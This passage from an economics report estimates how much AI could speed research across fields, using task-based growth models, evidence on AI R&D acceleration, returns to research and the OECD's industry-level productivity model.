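With a fixed budget, the speed-up is one divided by this. As λ becomes infinite, the term for machines disappears, and the limit on the speed-up is

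(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

About two thirds of research spending in the US and other rich countries pays for labour, so Jones usually sets s to one third. With σ = 0.5, infinitely good machines then make progress only 2.25 times as fast. If σ were zero, a lab would need its tasks in fixed proportions, and progress would be at most 1.5 times as fast, entirely because the lab could spend its old machine budget on people. The rest of the gain at σ = 0.5 comes from partly substituting abundant machine work for scarce human work.

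Even 2.25 is probably too high for AI alone, because much of the non-labour budget pays for buildings, materials and laboratory equipment. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, the limit falls to 1.44.

The limit rises a great deal if AI also takes over tasks from people. Let h be the fraction of human tasks that people keep, f the initial automation share and f′ the new one. The speed-up is then

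[h × (1 − s) + s × (f′/f) × λ^(−(1−σ))]^(−1/(1−σ))

With infinitely good machines, only the first term remains. If AI takes over 25% of human tasks, h is 0.75 and the limit is 4. If it takes over 90%, the limit is 225. The table shows how much these limits depend on σ. The column for σ = 0.5 contains the figures from Jones, and the other columns use the same formula.

| Share of human tasks AI takes over | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 | σ = 0.8 |
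|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| 25% | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 90% | 15 | 225 | 3,375 | about 760,000 |

All of these figures assume that every machine in the lab becomes infinitely good. If half of the initial machine budget instead pays for telescopes, centrifuges and buildings that do not improve, then with 90% of human tasks automated and σ = 0.5, this equipment becomes the main constraint and the limit is about 18 instead of 225.

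Jones calls AI transformative for a field if it makes progress ten times as fast. With σ = 0.5, AI must take over roughly half of human research tasks to do this, however intelligent it is. Beyond that point, the productivity required of machines falls sharply as AI takes over more tasks. Machines have to become about 100 times as productive if AI takes over 60% of human tasks, but only about ten times as productive if it takes over 80%.

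Extending mediocre machines to more tasks helps much less. If machines start with half of the research tasks and a third of the spending, then take over the remaining tasks without getting any better, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast. All of this gain comes from machines being cheaper than people at the tasks they do.

Jones takes the automation share and the quality of machines as given. In a more recent model, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), both depend on progress in AI. Research tasks are again complements. Each 1% improvement in AI technology raises the research input from a unit of computing power by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. Automation can therefore lead to further automation, and a current limit on research may stop applying as AI improves.

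### Evidence for σ in research

The main evidence that σ is near 0.5 comes from Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*. They estimated an equation of the same form in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Their estimates of σ were below one in every field, with a median near 0.5.

But their data capture differences among researchers, not machines. A σ of 0.5 therefore means that a strong researcher cannot easily make up for a weak one. Jones argues that the same principles apply to machines, which is plausible but untested. Labs may be able to adjust more when the abundant input is cheap computation. A chemist who can simulate a million molecules for almost nothing might redesign a project to need fewer physical experiments, and such redesigns would raise σ over time.

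Jones supports the estimate with several historical cases. Computers made matrix calculations almost free, but economists do not understand the economy thousands of times better. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, solved a hard problem without greatly speeding up drug design as a whole. These cases are good evidence that σ is below one, but they don't establish whether it is 0.5 or 0.8, and the table above shows how much that difference matters.

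He also cites Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science that combines the speeds of a program's parts as a harmonic mean, which he equates with σ = 0.5. If anything, the law suggests a lower σ. When the part that takes up a third of a program's running time becomes instantaneous, the program runs 1.5 times as fast, which is the limit for σ = 0 in the table. All the running time then goes to the remaining parts, just as a lab can move its budget to the tasks that still need it.

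The same difference affects an illustration Jones gave in a talk, transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026). Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at half of the tasks in cancer research, while productivity at the other half stays at one. The harmonic average of one and infinity is two, so progress only doubles. If the first half of the tasks also took half of the budget and the lab can now spend that money elsewhere, the formula gives a fourfold speed-up.

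Bronwyn Hall (2025) published a comment on the paper. According to Jones, Hall examines how to measure the spending shares and what they imply, and describes how computing affected particle physics. Computers radically improved some of the field's key tasks, but people still do a large share of the important research tasks, partly because new tools can create new work for them. This makes forecasts of automation less reliable, because a survey of today's tasks misses the ones that AI will create. For example, with machines ten times better and σ = 0.5, a field where people keep 20% of their tasks would move 9.6 times as fast. If new work raised that share to 40%, the field would move only 5.3 times as fast.

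Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, agree with Jones that broad coverage of tasks matters more than narrow superintelligence. They also list regulatory approval and human adoption among the bottlenecks. The equations have no separate terms for these, so a modeller would have to treat them as tasks AI cannot do, or as delays. Agrawal and colleagues also point to a more optimistic argument, that algorithms that turn researchers' hunches into hypotheses might change how science works. A fixed list of tasks may not capture this change.

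Writers who expect faster progress often choose a higher σ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines cognitive and physical research inputs with σ = 1, and uses labour's share of the economy to estimate the weight of cognitive work. Suppose that weight is 0.6 and AI raises cognitive input a thousandfold while physical input stays fixed. Research effort then rises about 63-fold, and would keep rising without limit if cognitive input kept growing. With σ = 0.5 and the same weights, research effort could never rise more than 2.5-fold.

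Software research also needs a physical input, computing power, to test ideas. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), study the σ between research computing and cognitive labour inside AI firms, which is a more direct measure for software than estimates based on teams of people. If this σ is below one, software research could run short of computing power even after AI does all the thinking.

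### The double bottleneck

Jones argues that economic growth faces a "double bottleneck", because slow tasks hold back progress within each field of research and slow fields hold back total productivity. Similarly, he argues that curing heart disease would extend lives by less than one might expect, because people would still develop cancer and dementia.

Putting the formula for one field into the two-sector economy from the first section combines the two bottlenecks. In this example, σ is 0.5 both between research tasks and between sectors. Machines initially do half of the tasks in every field and account for a third of research spending. These numbers imply that machines already cost a quarter of what people would for the same tasks.

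In software research, AI takes over 80% of human tasks and machines become ten times as productive. People keep 20% of their tasks, and the automation share rises from 50% to 90%. The speed-up is

[0.2 × 2/3 + 1/3 × (0.9/0.5) × 10^(−0.5)]^(−2) = [0.133 + 0.190]^(−2) ≈ 9.6

In all other fields, AI takes over 10% of human tasks and machines get no better. The automation share rises to 55%, and the speed-up is

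[0.9 × 2/3 + 1/3 × (0.55/0.5)]^(−2) = [0.600 + 0.367]^(−2) ≈ 1.07

Software starts with 5% of spending. Without AI, its TFP grows 5% a year and TFP elsewhere grows 1%, so aggregate growth is 1.2%. With AI, TFP growth rises to about 48% in software and 1.07% elsewhere, and aggregate growth jumps to about 3.4%. After ten years, software's share of spending has fallen to 0.5%, and aggregate growth has fallen to about 1.3%.

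The table compares this case with two variations. In one, AI takes over all of software research instead of 80%. In the other, AI still takes over 80% of software research, but it takes over 30% of human tasks elsewhere instead of 10%.

| Case | Research speed, software | Research speed, elsewhere | Growth at once | Growth after ten years | Output gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
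| Main case | 9.6 | 1.07 | 3.4% | 1.3% | 8.5% |
| All software tasks automated | 22.5 | 1.07 | 6.6% | 1.1% | 9.5% |
| 30% of tasks automated elsewhere | 9.6 | 1.23 | 3.6% | 1.5% | 10.3% |

Automating the last fifth of software research more than doubles the speed of that research but adds only one percentage point to output after ten years. Modest extra automation in other fields adds almost twice as much, and the gap keeps growing. By year ten, growth is lowest in the case with the fastest software research, because the Baumol effect has been strongest there.

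These calculations hold the research multiples fixed for the whole decade, which overstates software's growth because ideas get harder to find. If returns to research in software were r = 1, for example, its growth would fall from 48% to about 11% a year within ten years, and the output gain in the main case would be about 5% instead of 8.5%.

However, the calculations leave out any effect of better software on the other fields. If better software helped AI take over more tasks in biology or engineering, the economy would move from the main case towards the last row of the table. In the San Francisco Fed talk, Jones also saw some hope for slow parts of the economy, because AI may suit services such as driving, medical diagnosis and legal work, where earlier technologies helped little.

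A small speed-up across all fields could still be very valuable. Jones calculates that if productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's. If growth rises in proportion to research speed, research would have to speed up by about 44%, and the gain would have to last. That speed-up matches the 1.44 limit for a field where infinitely good AI does half of the machine tasks and takes over no human ones.

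## How much AI speeds research in software, biology, energy and manufacturing

A multi-sector model needs estimates of how much AI speeds up research in each field and how quickly the returns to that research diminish. The data on speed are fairly good for AI research itself, weaker for mathematics and drug discovery, and mostly anecdotal for energy and manufacturing. Economists have estimated how quickly returns diminish in more fields, but with large margins of error.

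### AI research and other software

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Over eleven weeks, they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

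The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure falls to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

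METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

Outsiders can't check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The benchmarks are also becoming less useful as models approach the maximum scores. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure in public models too. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

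Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, based an estimate on the amount of code people write. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps with nothing else, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other work is one. Each researcher's output then rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

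This result hardly depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, researchers respond to faster coding by spending more time on other work, so AI must make an hour of coding 23 times as productive for them to produce eight times as much code. Output per researcher still rises about 2.75 times.

Kwa prefers an estimate of about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. The estimate falls to about 2 if AI also uses nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, a rough figure from a small 2025 trial. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

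Research also needs computing power, which faster coding does not provide. Under a rule of thumb that Kwa cites, research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If computing power stays the same, researchers who produce 2.5 times as much make research about 1.7 times as fast. This is close to the 1.8 implied by METR's later assessment, but the exponents are guesses and both figures describe the same company.

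The same calculation gives some rare evidence on σ between research tasks when machines do part of the work. If σ were zero, the amount of code could at most double. If σ were between zero and 0.5, Anthropic's researchers would have to spend less than 17% of their time on code, and AI would have to make each of those hours more than 23 times as productive. Kwa considers this unlikely and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. The median estimate from teams of human researchers, which Benjamin Jones uses, is therefore at the bottom of the plausible range for AI research.

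Self-reported gains are less reliable. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. In March 2026, Anthropic's employees reported a median fourfold gain in output. *My picture of the present in AI*, written around the same time, estimates that AI was speeding up research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI by a factor of only about 1.6.

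Outside the AI companies, progress in software is mixed. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares 2026 with earlier years for several kinds of discovery. Reports of security flaws rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 flaws in 2026 by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025. But programs that people have been optimising for years did not start improving faster. The chess engine Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and a leading commercial program for solving scheduling and logistics problems has not improved faster either.

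METR offers several possible explanations. People may have spent much more on searching for security flaws, AI may be better at that task, or AI companies may be keeping their best improvements secret. Counting discoveries can also exaggerate progress. In the first half of 2026, disclosed flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, but the number known to have been used in attacks rose only 10%.

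A modeller could not work out how fast TFP will grow in the software industry from even a precise estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output. The narrow abilities could improve faster without the broad ones doing so, for instance if AI gets much better at tasks where a computer can check the answer but not at tasks where people have to judge it. Faster AI research would then have little effect on other industries.

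### Mathematics

Mathematics needs almost no physical experiments, so it is a good test of whether AI will speed up thinking-heavy fields the most. By August 2026, AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists that year, including the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions.

It is still hard to say how much faster mathematics is moving. The famous lists of open problems are short, and many years pass between solutions. New papers in combinatorics roughly doubled, from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but METR warns that paper counts don't measure discovery. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that papers since 2022 do not seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems than before, and that errors have not become rarer. Brand's data end in June, before some of the most important results.

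A very large acceleration in mathematics research would add almost nothing to GDP directly, because people spend so little on mathematics. Any larger effect on growth would have to come through other fields.

### Drug research

A new drug usually takes about 15 years to go from initial idea to approval. The clinical figures in the table are US averages for 2011–20 from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group. The lengths of the first two stages are rough industry norms.

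| Stage | Usual length | Candidates that pass | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 3–4 years | – | About one year at some companies |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1–2 years | – | Little evidence |
| Phase 1 trial, mainly for safety | 2.3 years | 52% | Possibly a higher success rate |
| Phase 2 trial, the first real test of benefit | 3.6 years | 29% | No clear change |
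| Phase 3 trial, in many more patients | 3.3 years | 58% | Too few drugs to tell |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% | Little evidence |

AI has had the clearest effect on the first stage of drug development. Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI, reports that 22 of its programmes between 2021 and 2024 took an average of 13 months to produce a molecule ready for safety testing. This figure is self-reported, so it is weaker evidence than an outside assessment, but other AI drug companies report similar times. If the first stage falls from three and a half years to one, the whole process falls from about 15.5 years to 13, making it only 1.2 times as fast.

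The evidence on success rates is more limited. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase 1 trials succeeded, well above the usual rate. In Phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about the usual rate, though the sample is small. One explanation is that AI is good at designing safe molecules with drug-like properties but not yet at predicting which biological targets matter for a disease.

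Results from 2025 were also mixed. Insilico's drug for a fatal lung disease improved breathing in a 71-patient Phase 2 trial. Another AI company, Recursion, abandoned its most advanced drug after longer follow-up did not confirm an early benefit. In December, Takeda announced that a psoriasis drug designed using computer simulation had succeeded in Phase 3.

There is little sign that AI has shortened clinical trials. AI tools can find suitable patients sooner and draft documents, but most claims of large savings come from companies that sell the tools.

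Better success rates could raise the output of drug research without making any trial shorter. At the rates in the table, about 8% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 win approval. If AI doubled the success rate in Phase 2, that share would rise to about 16%, yielding twice as many approved drugs from the same number of candidates. In a growth model, this would count as a doubling of research speed, although patients would wait years for the first extra drugs.

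### Energy and manufacturing

In energy and manufacturing research, AI has mostly sped up the search for new materials. Google DeepMind announced in 2023 that an AI system had predicted 380,000 stable crystals, some of which might be useful in batteries or solar cells. Researchers at Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used AI to narrow 32 million possible battery materials to 18 in about 80 hours and had a working prototype within nine months.

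Automated laboratories are meant to speed up the next stage, making and testing the materials. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists disputed many of the identifications and argued that none of the compounds was new. In 2025, researchers at North Carolina State University described an automated system that collects at least ten times as much data as earlier ones by measuring reactions continuously instead of waiting for each to finish. It works for materials that form quickly in a liquid, so the gain may not apply to steel or concrete.

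These examples don't measure how much faster a whole field moves. The best-known attempt to measure this turned out to be unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials when they used AI. In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the work originated, announced that it had no confidence in the data.

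After a material is discovered, engineers have to learn how to make it cheaply and find out whether it lasts. Perovskites, a class of solar material, were first used in a solar cell in 2009, but the first commercial panels containing them shipped only in 2024. One reason is that the early cells broke down within hours or days, while buyers expect a panel to last 25 years. If finding a material takes 3 years of a 15-year process, eliminating that stage would make the whole process only 1.25 times as fast.

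Factory research has similar delays. An engineer with a new process has to build a pilot line, run it long enough to find the defects, and then try again at full scale. Companies often say AI has improved their yields or reduced downtime, but they rarely publish comparisons with similar plants that did not use it.

Permits and construction slow deployment after the research is done. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a typical US power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to operating, compared with less than two years in 2008. The first new reactor at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia took ten years from first concrete to commercial operation. TSMC announced its first chip factory in Arizona in 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024, with a process it was already using in Taiwan.

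If every new technology takes five years to deploy, faster research still raises TFP growth by the full amount, but five years later. A limit on how much companies can build each year is a more serious problem, because better designs would then arrive faster than they could be used.

Manufacturers also learn from production, which is partly why the price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% with each doubling of the total number ever made. AI might help them learn more from each factory, but they would still need to build factories. Models in which all progress comes from research omit this learning.

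### Returns to research

Equal speed-ups in research would not produce equal advances in technology, because returns to research differ between fields. Bloom and colleagues measured these returns by comparing a technology's growth rate with the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculated this number by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker.

For computer chips, the measure of progress was the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled regularly under Moore's law. It grew about 35% a year, while research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, or about 7% a year. Dividing 35 by 7 gives returns (r) of about 5. Ideas for better chips got harder to find, but each one brought a large improvement.

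In agriculture, Bloom and colleagues used crop yields as well as TFP. In medicine, they counted new drugs and the years of life saved by falling death rates from cancer and heart disease. New drug approvals per effective researcher fell by a factor of about five between 1970 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues did not calculate r for medicine, so modellers who want a value for biology have to use one from another field.

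The table compares these estimates with two for software. The last column shows how much more advanced a technology would eventually be if research effort increased tenfold and then grew at its old rate.

| Field | Measure of progress | r | Eventual gain from ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | 5 | 100,000-fold |
| Semiconductor industry | TFP | 2.5 | About 300-fold |
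| Frontier AI | Computing efficiency | 1.07 | 12-fold |
| Chess engines | Computing efficiency | 0.83 | 7-fold |
| US agriculture | TFP | 0.45 | 2.8-fold |
| Whole US economy | TFP | 0.32 | 2.1-fold |
| Corn | Yield | 0.14–0.22 | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |

The gains would take decades to arrive, and the formula ignores physical limits, which would matter long before chips became 100,000 times as dense. A tenfold rise in transistors per chip also does not make the semiconductor industry ten times as productive, which is why r is lower for the industry's TFP than for transistor density.

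Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used a different statistical method on the data for the whole economy and got a similar r of about 0.25. But they found that research effort and TFP rose together so steadily that 66 years of data contain only about three years' worth of information for separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. They could not reject the hypothesis that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, has no effect on TFP. It would be strange if research had no effect, so the problem is more likely to be the measure of effort.

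Research by Fort and colleagues challenges the finding more directly. According to *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, by the think tank EIG, they examined more than four decades of data on US firms and found that firms were getting, if anything, more ideas per dollar of research, and that ideas still helped firms grow. But growth slowed across all firms, regardless of their research. EIG suggests slower spread of ideas between firms, an ageing population and regulation as possible causes. If this is right, AI could produce many more ideas without raising aggregate growth by much, because the bottleneck lies outside research.

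For software, Erdil and colleagues measured how much less computing power a program needs to perform as well as before. For the chess program Stockfish, a gain of about 143 rating points is equivalent to making it 2.7 times as efficient. Stockfish gains 50 points a year, so its efficiency improves by about 42% a year. For computer vision, they measured the computing power needed to recognise images with a given accuracy. Their estimates of r range widely here, from about 0.8 to 2.4, because there are few data points. *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI automation, uses 1.25 as a typical value for software.

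The value of r also depends heavily on the definition of effort. The number of people working on the best chess engines grew from almost nothing, while the number working on game-playing programs of all kinds grew more slowly. Counting only the narrower group lowers r because it divides the same progress by faster growth in effort.

Estimates of r for frontier AI differ mainly because nobody outside the companies knows how fast efficiency is improving. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. If research effort grows 2.5-fold a year, r ranges from 0.44 to 2.5. Threefold efficiency growth gives an r of 1.2 (log 3 ÷ log 2.5, since growth this fast requires logarithms). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates r at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

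Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Certain improvements save much more computing power in large models than in small ones, so estimates from small experiments can be too low. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also separates two kinds of improvement that a single efficiency figure combines: those that make an existing ability cheaper to run and those that let a company train a more capable model with the same computing power.

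The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues would weight each input by its share of research spending, but they found no public data on what companies spend on running AI models for research. This use of AI is probably growing quickly, so leaving it out would make the estimate of r too high.

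### Equipment and the spread of AI-heavy methods

AI could also change the mix of people and equipment that research needs. US universities spend about 4% of their research budgets on capital equipment and software. The share is 6% across science and engineering, 14% in chemistry, and 15% in physics and materials science. Benjamin Jones's figure of one third is higher because it covers all non-labour costs, in industry as well as universities.

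Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) asked in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* what would happen if every field came to depend on equipment as much as AI research does. They estimated how much computing power and researchers' skill each contributed to progress across 151 image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2021. According to their results, a laboratory using deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would be about five times as capital-intensive as current US science and engineering.

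Equipment matters for growth because its quantity can rise with the economy, while the number of scientists is limited by population. When research depends more on equipment, faster growth pays for more equipment, which leads to more ideas and still faster growth. In their model, long-run TFP growth is

(c + l) ÷ (β − c) × population growth

Here c is the percentage by which 1% more research equipment increases the flow of new ideas, l is the corresponding percentage for researchers, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

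In one illustration, Besiroglu and colleagues set β to 0.5 and l to 0.4. If equipment's share of research costs rises from 6% to 30%, c rises from about 0.03 to 0.17, and TFP grows about 1.9 times as fast. Their own estimates imply that TFP growth would rise to between 1.7 and 2 times its average rate over the past 70 years, and they expect the increase to be permanent.

The value of β is optimistic, though. With β = 3, which is closer to the estimate for the whole economy, the same change makes growth only 1.4 times as fast. The model also treats all research as one sector, so it describes a world in which AI-heavy methods spread everywhere, not only through software.

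The image-recognition models are also a favourable case, because a computer can run and score an experiment without any manual work. Giving a biology laboratory five times as much computing power would not have the same effect if its researchers were waiting for cells to grow.

### Whether the slower fields will catch up

The most common argument that slower fields will catch up with software is that simulation will replace experiments. Carmakers already run many of their crash tests on computers, and the United States has maintained its nuclear weapons without a full test since 1992. In April 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to replace some animal testing with computer models and laboratory-grown tissue, which could shorten safety testing in drug development.

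Engineers can simulate car crashes and nuclear explosions because physicists know the underlying equations well. Nobody has comparable equations for the human body, so AI has to learn biology from experimental data. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over roughly fifty years. No collection of that size and quality exists for the effects of drugs on patients. Simulation is therefore likely to spread sooner in engineering than in medicine, and biology may need a period of heavy experimentation first.

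Robots could remove a different bottleneck by running laboratories day and night, and eventually by building pilot plants and power stations. This would reduce the share of research tasks that only people can do. In Benjamin Jones's formula, reducing that share has a much larger effect than making AI smarter. However, robots cannot make a tumour grow or a battery age naturally any faster. They also have to be manufactured in large numbers, so a slow manufacturing sector could limit how quickly they help the other slow fields.

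Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, but testing and authorisation took another eleven months. Even that was years faster than usual, because governments paid in advance, companies overlapped stages that they would normally run in sequence, and the disease was so common that trials produced results quickly. Some delays in medicine therefore come from funding and rules, which governments might change if AI designed many promising drugs. A trial of a drug that slows dementia would still take years, because the disease progresses slowly.

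Even if robots and simulation made research effort ten times as large in every field, returns would still differ between fields. With the values of r in the table, AI systems would eventually be about 12 times as efficient as they would have been without the increase, while economy-wide TFP would only double. To match the gain in AI, the rest of the economy would need about 2,000 times as much research effort.

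## The OECD model of uneven AI gains across industries

Economists at the OECD have estimated how much AI could raise TFP in each industry over ten years. Their model covers AI in production, not in research, so it can't show what happens when AI speeds up software research more than drug research. It is still useful because it measures the Baumol effect industry by industry and includes what industries sell to one another.

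In *Miracle or Myth* (2024), Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual US TFP growth. Their 2026 paper, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the exercise for 65 US industries and put the upper end at 0.9 percentage points.

### From tasks to industries

For each industry, the calculation multiplies three numbers:

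TFP gain over ten years = gain on each exposed task × share of tasks exposed × share of firms using AI

In the model, the gain on each task is 30%. *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"*, by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, reviews seven studies of workers using AI. The average gain was 37%, or 31% without the coding studies. For example, customer service staff handled 15% more requests per hour, and programmers in one trial finished a task in 56% less time.

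These two figures are not comparable, because someone who needs 40% less time per task can complete 67% more tasks in an hour. After converting every result to output per hour, Filippucci and colleagues find an average gain of 57%, or 41% without coding. They keep the 30% as a cautious assumption. They apply it to TFP rather than to labour alone, because a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a computer and a desk.

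The OECD model bases exposure on published ratings of the tasks that make up each occupation. A task counts as exposed if a 2023 language model could help someone do it at least 50% faster. A broader measure adds tasks that would also need extra software built on top of the language model. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), a version for the G7 countries, puts exposure at 50–80% in finance, information technology, publishing and professional services, depending on the measure, and at only about 10–30% in farming, mining and construction.

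The 2024 paper assumes that either 23% or 40% of firms will have adopted AI after ten years. Adoption means regular use in a firm's core business, so drafting an occasional email with AI doesn't count. The lower rate roughly matches US firms' adoption of electricity ten years after a practical version appeared, and the higher rate roughly matches their adoption of computers and the internet over the same period.

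In an industry with half of its tasks exposed and 23% adoption, TFP rises by 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.23 = 3.5% over the decade. With 80% of tasks exposed and 40% adoption, it rises by 9.6%. In an industry like construction, TFP rises by 0.7% and 3.6% in the same two cases.

In *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimate ten-year productivity gains ranging from 1–2% in farming, fishing and mining to 15–20% in information technology, finance and professional services. The upper figures require the second group of industries to adopt AI much faster than average. Even if 80% of an industry's tasks are exposed to AI, more than 60% of its firms must use AI for productivity to rise by 15%.

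All these gains are small compared with those in the two-sector example, where TFP in the fast sector grew 40% a year. With a task gain of 30%, no industry can gain more than 30% in total, even if AI helps with every task at every firm.

The 2024 version includes pharmaceuticals, utilities and machinery as separate industries, but none of them has a research sector. In the model, AI raises a drug company's TFP by speeding up its staff's existing tasks, not by helping them find better drugs.

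### Adding up the industries

To get from industries to the whole economy, Filippucci and colleagues use a model that builds on Baqaee and Farhi's. Each industry produces

yᵢ = Aᵢ × F(Lᵢ, Xᵢ)

where Lᵢ is its own labour and capital, Xᵢ is a bundle of inputs that it buys from other industries, and Aᵢ is its TFP. Buyers then combine the industries' products:

Y = [Σᵢ αᵢ × cᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here cᵢ is final purchases from industry i and αᵢ is a weight. Official data on value added and on trade between industries determine the weights.

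AI affects total productivity in three ways. The direct effect is the extra output each industry gets from its own inputs. The input-output multiplier arises because industries pay less for what they buy from each other. A builder, for example, pays less for accounting and legal advice. The third is the reallocation of activity between industries, known as the Baumol effect.

Hulten's theorem gives the sum of the first two. The multiplier is easy to overestimate because sales weights add up to well over one. Suppose a law firm spends half its revenue on supplies, and AI makes its own staff and offices 10% more productive. The firm's total costs then fall by only about 5%. Because its sales are twice its value added, weighting the 5% by sales gives the same contribution to national TFP as weighting the 10% by value added. The multiplier would add more only if AI also reduced the supplies the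 firm needs.

The published totals fit this reading. If 35% of US tasks are exposed, 23% adoption gives an average gain of 0.30 × 0.35 × 0.23 = 2.4%, or 0.24 points a year. If 52% are exposed, as under the broader measure, 40% adoption gives 0.62 points a year. These results nearly match the two ends of the 2024 range. Raising adoption to 60% would give 0.94 points, which could account for the higher figure in 2026. For Finland, *GenAI, Growth, and the Multi-Sector Multipliers* (Kuusi, 2025) finds substantial multipliers between industries, but its baseline scenarios still add less than 0.5 points to annual growth.

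The 2024 estimates correspond to 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points of annual labour productivity growth, with a standard allowance for the extra investment that higher TFP brings. By comparison, computing added about 1 to 1.5 percentage points to the annual rate in the United States between 1995 and 2005.

The results differ between countries partly because the exposed industries make up a larger share of some economies. The five most exposed account for about a quarter of the US economy but only around 15% of the economies of Germany, Italy and Japan. In the G7 version, AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points in Italy and Japan.

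### The size of the Baumol effect

Filippucci and colleagues ran five scenarios. The table combines their descriptions with details from a later presentation, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025), *Miracle or Myth*.

| Scenario | Adoption | Demand | Labour and capital | Baumol effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low adoption | 23% | σ near one | Move freely | Very small |
| 2. High adoption, broader exposure | 40% | σ near one | Move freely | Very small |
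| 3. As 2, but with uneven adoption | 40% on average | σ very low | Cannot move | Reduces the gain |
| 4. Very large gains in the most exposed industries | 40% | σ very low | Cannot move | Reduces the gain by a third |
| 5. AI combined with robots | 40% | σ very low | Cannot move | None |

In the fourth scenario, AI doubles productivity at exposed tasks in the three most exposed industries and raises it by 14% elsewhere. The 2024 column instead describes this as a doubling of TFP itself, in four industries. In the fifth scenario, robots extend the gains to manual work, so farming and construction improve along with finance. The Baumol effect disappears even though demand is just as rigid, because no industry falls far behind.

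The abstract of the newer paper, in the American Economic Association's *AI and Productivity* (2026), contains a more general version of the condition. The Baumol effect is small if σ is close to one or if labour and capital can move freely, so it is large only when demand is rigid and workers cannot easily change industries.

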